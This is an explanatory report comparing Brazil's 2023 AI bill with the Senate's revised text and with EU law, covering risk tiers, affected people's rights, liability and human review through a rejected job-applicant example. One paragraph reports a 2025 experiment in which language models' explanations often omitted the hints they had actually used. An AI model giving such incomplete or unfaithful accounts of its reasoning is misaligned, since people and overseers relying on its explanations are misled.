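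An unfavourable assessment does not automatically stop a system. Article 21 requires public bodies to discontinue a high-risk system if they can't eliminate or substantially reduce its risks. Private companies face no equivalent rule, so their assessments mainly produce evidence, and the authority would have to use its general power of suspension to stop a system.

The Senate committee gave sector regulators more control over the assessments and moved public participation to a later stage. A health regulator probably understands diagnostic software better than a general authority does. But people consulted after a launch have less chance of changing the design.

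The European counterpart, the fundamental rights impact assessment, covers fewer organizations. It applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. Developers have separate duties to manage risks and show that their systems comply. The 2023 bill requires a rights assessment for every high-risk use and requires the conclusions to be published.

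### Are the duties too costly, and did Brazil copy them from Europe?

When the Senate committee debated the tiers on 1 July 2024, six of the eight guests listed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024) represented or advised companies or business groups. According to the same document, the federal audit court warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. Senator Vanderlan Cardoso proposed changing the high-risk list to avoid what his amendment, in the Senado Federal records, calls an unnecessary regulatory cost. FIEMG (2025), the federation of industries of the state of Minas Gerais, describes the protection of fundamental rights as the bill's main purpose.

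In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI rules would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. These figures come from a model of what an early draft of the European law would require, not from companies' accounts. They can't be applied directly to Brazil, where wages and duties differ, but they suggest that the burden depends heavily on how much a system is worth, which supports Campos's concern about small developers.

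The jurists started from the premise that protecting rights and creating economic value are compatible. That is true, but it doesn't show that each duty is worth the burden it imposes. The case for the duties is strongest where a mistaken decision can deprive someone of a job or their liberty, and weakest for tools that only support such decisions.

The drafting commission borrowed wording for its high-risk list from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, although it denied that its draft was a "legal transplant" and stressed Brazil's structural inequalities, especially racism. Several entries on policing closely follow the Portuguese version of that proposal. They refer to individuals as *pessoas singulares*, the usual legal term in Portugal, while Brazilian law and most of the bill use *pessoas naturais*.

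Other parts are more distinctive. The jurists took their definitions of discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status in Brazil, and devoted a chapter to the rights of affected people. CGI.br, the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy, considers the definition of indirect discrimination fundamental because AI can have unforeseen effects. The bill as a whole therefore can't fairly be called a copy of Europe's rules, though parts of the list can. Borrowing also helps companies that sell in both markets, because they can reuse some of their compliance work.

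The Senate committee deliberately moved away from the European model. Gomes said his version relied much less on checks before launch, and he cited criticism of Europe's approach as disproportionate and static. The EU's bans have applied since February 2025, and most high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone those duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Brazilian legislators therefore still have very little European evidence of what the high-risk duties cost or how well they protect people.

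## What can an affected person demand, and who pays for harm?

The risk tiers also determine what individuals can demand. The 2023 bill gives rights to everyone an AI system affects, whether or not they use it. They can learn that AI is in use, get an explanation, contest the outcome and ask for human review, and the bill protects them from discrimination. The Senate text keeps these rights but limits explanation, contestation and human review to people affected by high-risk systems. It also replaces most of the bill's liability rules with references to existing law.

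### Which rights apply to which systems?

The table compares the 2023 bill, as published by the Senado Federal, with the Senate articles reproduced in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies.

| Right | 2023 bill | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | Art. 7: every system, before the person signs up for it or uses it | Art. 5: every system, except those used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence |
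| Explanation | Art. 8: every system, within 15 days, extendable once by another 15 | Arts. 6 and 7: high risk only, within a "reasonable" time, subject to trade secrets |
| Contestation | Art. 9: every system, if the outcome has relevant legal effects or a significant impact; no deadline | Art. 6: high risk only; no deadline |
| Human review | Art. 10: same trigger as contestation, unless review is demonstrably impossible; no deadline | Art. 6: high risk only, depending on context, risk and the state of the art; no deadline |
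| Non-discrimination | Art. 12: every system, but allows distinctions with a reasonable and legitimate justification | Art. 5: every system, for "unlawful or abusive" discrimination |

The 2023 bill is also more specific about what people must be told. An explanation has to cover the main factors behind the decision, the data and their source, and how much the AI system contributed. The Senate text requires "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information and leaves the details and deadlines to the authority, which may simplify the procedure for small firms.

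Article 11 of the 2023 bill requires a human to make the final decision, not just review it afterward, when the decision could endanger someone's life or have effects that are hard to reverse. The Senate's chapter on rights has no equivalent. According to an opinion article by the researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins in Brasil de Fato, senators also removed most of the bill's separate protections for workers, including human review of automated decisions about them.

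The Senate text is broader in that it gives rights to affected groups as well as individuals. Senator Esperidião Amin objected that its definition included people whom a system affects only indirectly, or even benefits, and that this created legal uncertainty. The Senado Federal published his amendment, which he later withdrew. His criticism of the definition was reasonable, but the problem is probably small in practice because people who benefit from a decision have little reason to contest it.

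The coalition wants the high-risk rights to apply to any system that demonstrably causes harm or danger, whatever its tier. This would help people harmed by a misclassified system, but it would also leave companies unsure in advance which systems must be able to produce explanations.

### What does the data protection law already guarantee?

Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, already gives people some rights over automated decisions. Article 20 lets them request a review of decisions that affect their interests and rest solely on automated processing of their personal data. On request, the company must explain its criteria and procedures, except for trade secrets. If it withholds information on that ground, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

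The law originally required a human reviewer. A provisional measure removed the requirement in December 2018, and in July 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. A company can therefore have a second algorithm check the first. It can also argue that Article 20 doesn't apply if an employee approved the decision, however quickly.

Both versions of the AI bill address these weaknesses by providing for human review and covering recommendations as well as decisions, but the Senate text does so only for high-risk systems. People affected by other systems would still have the weaker right in Article 20.

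Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) criticises the weak practical effect of another LGPD right, which lets people object to certain uses of their data. X, LinkedIn and Meta began using their users' data to train AI by default, and the organisation considers the authority's response insufficient. It proposes an explicit right to refuse such training, whatever the system's risk level.

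Deputies may also legislate on these rights outside the AI bill. In June 2026 a committee approved a consumer bill that includes a right to human review of automated decisions and audits for algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the AI bill had 37 other proposals attached to it by 1 October.

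### How would a rejected job applicant use these rights?

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a company that screens CVs with a filter bought from a software supplier. The filter scores each applicant out of 100, deducts 15 points for an employment gap of more than a year, and rejects anyone below 60. She took two years off after having a child, scores 52 and is rejected within minutes. Both versions of the bill class hiring filters as high risk, so she has all the rights in the table.

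Under the 2023 bill, she should have been told before applying that software would screen her, who operates it, what data it uses and what part humans play. The Senate text requires a simpler notice about her "interactions" with AI. The employer might argue that she interacted only with a web form and that the filter ran later. That defence would be weak because the Senate text also requires companies to tell people how to exercise their rights over high-risk systems, and people can't exercise rights over a filter they don't know about.

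If she asks for an explanation on 1 March, the 2023 bill gives the employer until 16 March, or 31 March if the case is complex. The reply should mention the gap and, where appropriate, how much it counted. She would then know that without the deduction she would have scored 67 and passed. Under the Senate text she should also learn the reason, but the authority would first have to define a reasonable time for the reply.

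She can now challenge the decision. If the filter misread her dates, the 2023 bill lets her correct them. If the dates are right, her best argument is indirect discrimination, because women interrupt their careers to care for children more often than men do. The employer can reply that recent experience matters for this job, but would have to justify the deduction.

An explanation of her own case won't show how the filter treated other women. The public summary of the impact assessment doesn't have to include test results either, so she may need a court to order their disclosure. Both versions of the bill allow collective lawsuits, which suit this problem better because a union or a public prosecutor can seek figures for all applicants.

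She can also ask a person to reconsider her application. But neither version sets a deadline for the review or suspends the hiring process in the meantime, so a reviewer could agree with her after the company has filled the job.

To get compensation under the 2023 bill, she would have to prove that the filter caused her harm, but not that the employer or supplier was careless. Under the Senate text, a judge would first have to decide whether she must prove fault. Even if she wins, she is unlikely to receive the full salary, since she might not have got the job anyway. Brazilian courts can compensate her for the lost chance of getting it, which would be about one in five if the filter had kept her off a shortlist of five equally strong candidates. They can also award damages for the discrimination itself.

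### Who pays when a system causes harm?

Under a fault-based rule, the victim has to prove that someone acted carelessly. With presumed fault, the defendant has to prove that it took care. Under strict liability, the defendant's care doesn't matter, but the victim must still prove the harm and its cause.

The Chamber's earlier bill, PL 21/2020, favoured fault-based liability. The commission of jurists held a hearing on the subject on the morning of 13 May 2022. (Abboud's view of these rights and rules is not on record.) According to the transcript from the Senado Federal, Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro's state university, gave three reasons against the Chamber's rule:

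- A general preference for one kind of liability achieves little, because later laws would have to specify it anyway.
- If Brazilian law has a preference for risky activities, it is for strict liability, under Article 927 of the Civil Code.
- AI has too many uses for a single rule, just as medicine does.

Caitlin Mulholland, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, agreed. She argued that victims would struggle to prove fault when they can't see how a system reached its result. She also suggested compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

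Gisela Sampaio, a lawyer and professor, would choose strict liability if she had to choose one rule for the makers of self-driving cars and medical apps. But she thought a single rule for car owners and doctors would make even less sense, because a doctor who consults an app still chooses the treatment.

All four speakers on the panel opposed a general fault-based rule, so the hearing is a good source of arguments against such a rule but didn't test the arguments for it well. Not all the speakers asked for a new regime. Schreiber thought existing law could already handle AI in principle, and Mulholland thought the most suitable approach was to use the existing rules.

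The jurists nevertheless wrote new liability rules. Article 27 of the 2023 bill makes suppliers and operators strictly liable for harm from high-risk and excessive-risk systems, and presumes they are at fault for harm from other systems. Both rules apply however autonomous the system is. Under Article 28, companies are not liable if they prove that they didn't put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it, or that the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event was the sole cause of the harm. The Consumer Code still applies in consumer cases.

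For high-risk systems, each company pays "to the extent of its participation" in the harm. This may force a victim to work out how much of the harm came from the supplier's design and how much from the employer's settings, though it seems fair to the companies. The consumer group Idec (2024) wanted strict and joint liability for all AI systems, which would let a victim claim the full amount from either company and leave the companies to divide the cost between themselves. Pro-Música Brasil (2024), in a letter to senators, asked for developers to be strictly liable and always bear the burden of proof.

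The Senate's text instead refers consumer cases to the Consumer Code and other cases to the Civil Code and special laws, according to the current articles as quoted by Mulholland (2026) in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*. Under the Consumer Code, suppliers are generally strictly liable for defects, while independent professionals such as doctors are liable only if they are at fault. The Civil Code normally requires fault but imposes strict liability for inherently risky activities.

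The bill therefore returns largely, but not entirely, to existing liability law. In Civil Code cases, judges must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk when choosing the liability rule, so a victim of a high-risk system has a good argument for strict liability. Under Article 37, judges must also reverse the burden of proof when the victim is at a serious disadvantage or when the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. But victims lose guaranteed strict liability for systems in the top risk tiers and the automatic presumption of fault for systems below them.

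Mulholland calls this a setback. She argues that the jurists' rules gave companies a reason to assess risks and document decisions before anything went wrong, while the Senate text leaves judges to develop standards case by case. Her position has shifted since 2022, when she preferred the existing rules, though she read them as making strict liability the norm for AI.

A São Paulo case supports her concern about uncertainty. A professional voice artist alleged that an advertisement had used his voice without permission through an AI tool. The first court dismissed his claim because the voice was AI-generated. In October 2024 the appeal court overturned that decision and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. Existing law allowed his claim to proceed, but only after an appeal, and the ruling did not settle whether anyone owed him compensation. The legal scholars Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo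 da Guia Silva, whom Mulholland quotes, think judges can often adapt old rules to new technology.

The jurists' version is better for people like the job applicant, who would know before suing that she doesn't have to prove carelessness. Its weakness is that the liability rule depends on the high-risk list. If a company persuades a court that its system isn't on the list, the rule changes from strict liability to presumed fault, even though the harm is the same.

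### How does the EU handle explanation and liability?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which the organisation that used the system must provide. The right covers most listed high-risk uses, including hiring, but only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation. Like the Act, the Senate text limits the right to high-risk systems, which makes it closer to the European approach than the 2023 bill is.

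In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault-based liability but helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, presumed a causal link. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law. The revised directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

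But the directive covers only some harms, chiefly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination as such or purely financial loss. In Europe, the rejected applicant would therefore have to rely on anti-discrimination or data protection law, whereas Article 27 of the 2023 bill covers financial and moral harm without requiring a defect. The jurists' draft was much more generous to victims on liability than European law.

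### What if nobody can explain the model?

A company can explain a simple scoring rule exactly, but it may be unable to do so for a large neural network. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because a fluent explanation doesn't prove how a decision was made. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked how often the models' explanations mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may behave differently.

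But an affected person rarely needs a full account of the network. The applicant needs to know what data the employer used, what the cut-off was and what would have changed the result. The employer can test the last point by removing the gap from her CV and running the filter again. This test may not reveal every reason for her score, but it shows whether the gap made a difference.

Under the Senate text, companies must implement the rights that apply to high-risk systems in light of the state of the art. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that a system whose makers can't provide even a minimal explanation isn't fit for use. This objection is persuasive for hiring, where simpler methods exist, but less so for a medical system that detects disease much more accurately than any system its makers can explain, because banning it could lead to deaths.

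### Do explanations give away trade secrets?

If the law requires a supplier to disclose its source code or every weight in the model, the supplier may reasonably fear that competitors will copy its filter or that applicants will learn to game it. Telling one applicant that a two-year gap lowered her score by 15 points reveals much less.

The EU's top court ruled on this conflict in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

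The Senate text protects trade secrets, but its articles on explanation don't set out a procedure like the European one. The LGPD's audit power partly makes up for this, but an audit for discrimination doesn't give the applicant the reasons for the decision about her. Adding the European procedure would protect suppliers without letting them decide what counts as secret.

### Does human review change anything?

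Human reviewers can repeat errors in an AI system's advice. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people selected job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the advice favoured one racial group, they favoured that group too in up to 90% of cases. The participants were recruited online, and professionals handling formal complaints might take more care, but the result suggests that human review alone is not enough to prevent such errors.

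The 2023 bill partly addresses this problem. Article 20 requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand the systems' limits, recognise the tendency to over-rely on them, and override their results. The Senate text keeps a general duty of human oversight but waives it where oversight is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Companies must then take effective alternative measures. The coalition would instead keep systems that qualify for this waiver off the market.

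Neither version requires the reviewer to judge the case before seeing the machine's score, though this would be a useful safeguard and need not be very expensive. If a filter rejects 9,000 applicants and 5% of them request a review, the company has 450 cases to examine, which would take 75 hours at ten minutes each. The authority could also require companies to report how often reviewers reverse a decision, since a rate near zero would be a reason to investigate.

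### Would strict liability deter useful systems?

Strict liability can make a safer system more expensive than the human work it replaces. Suppose doctors miss ten tumours in every 1,000 scans and a system misses five. If three of the doctors' misses are due to carelessness, a fault-based rule makes them pay for those three. A strict rule could make the companies behind the system pay for all five.

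The Consumer Code already makes many suppliers strictly liable, so the 2023 bill would not expose them to an entirely new kind of risk. But Nelson Rosenvald, another speaker at the 2022 hearing, pointed out that the code still requires a defect, meaning that the product or service is less safe than people can expect. The 2023 bill doesn't require one, so the supplier of a medical system that performs exactly as promised could still owe compensation for harm caused by its remaining errors.

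Insurance would spread these costs but not remove them. Rosenvald suggested rewarding companies that take exceptional care, within a system of strict liability. A law could, for instance, lower their penalties without reducing the victim's compensation. For medical tools that demonstrably reduce errors, it would be better to make liability depend on a defect, which would still cover faulty products without penalising a hospital for choosing the safer option. The case for full strict liability is stronger in hiring, where the employer saves money by using the filter and the applicant has no say in its use.
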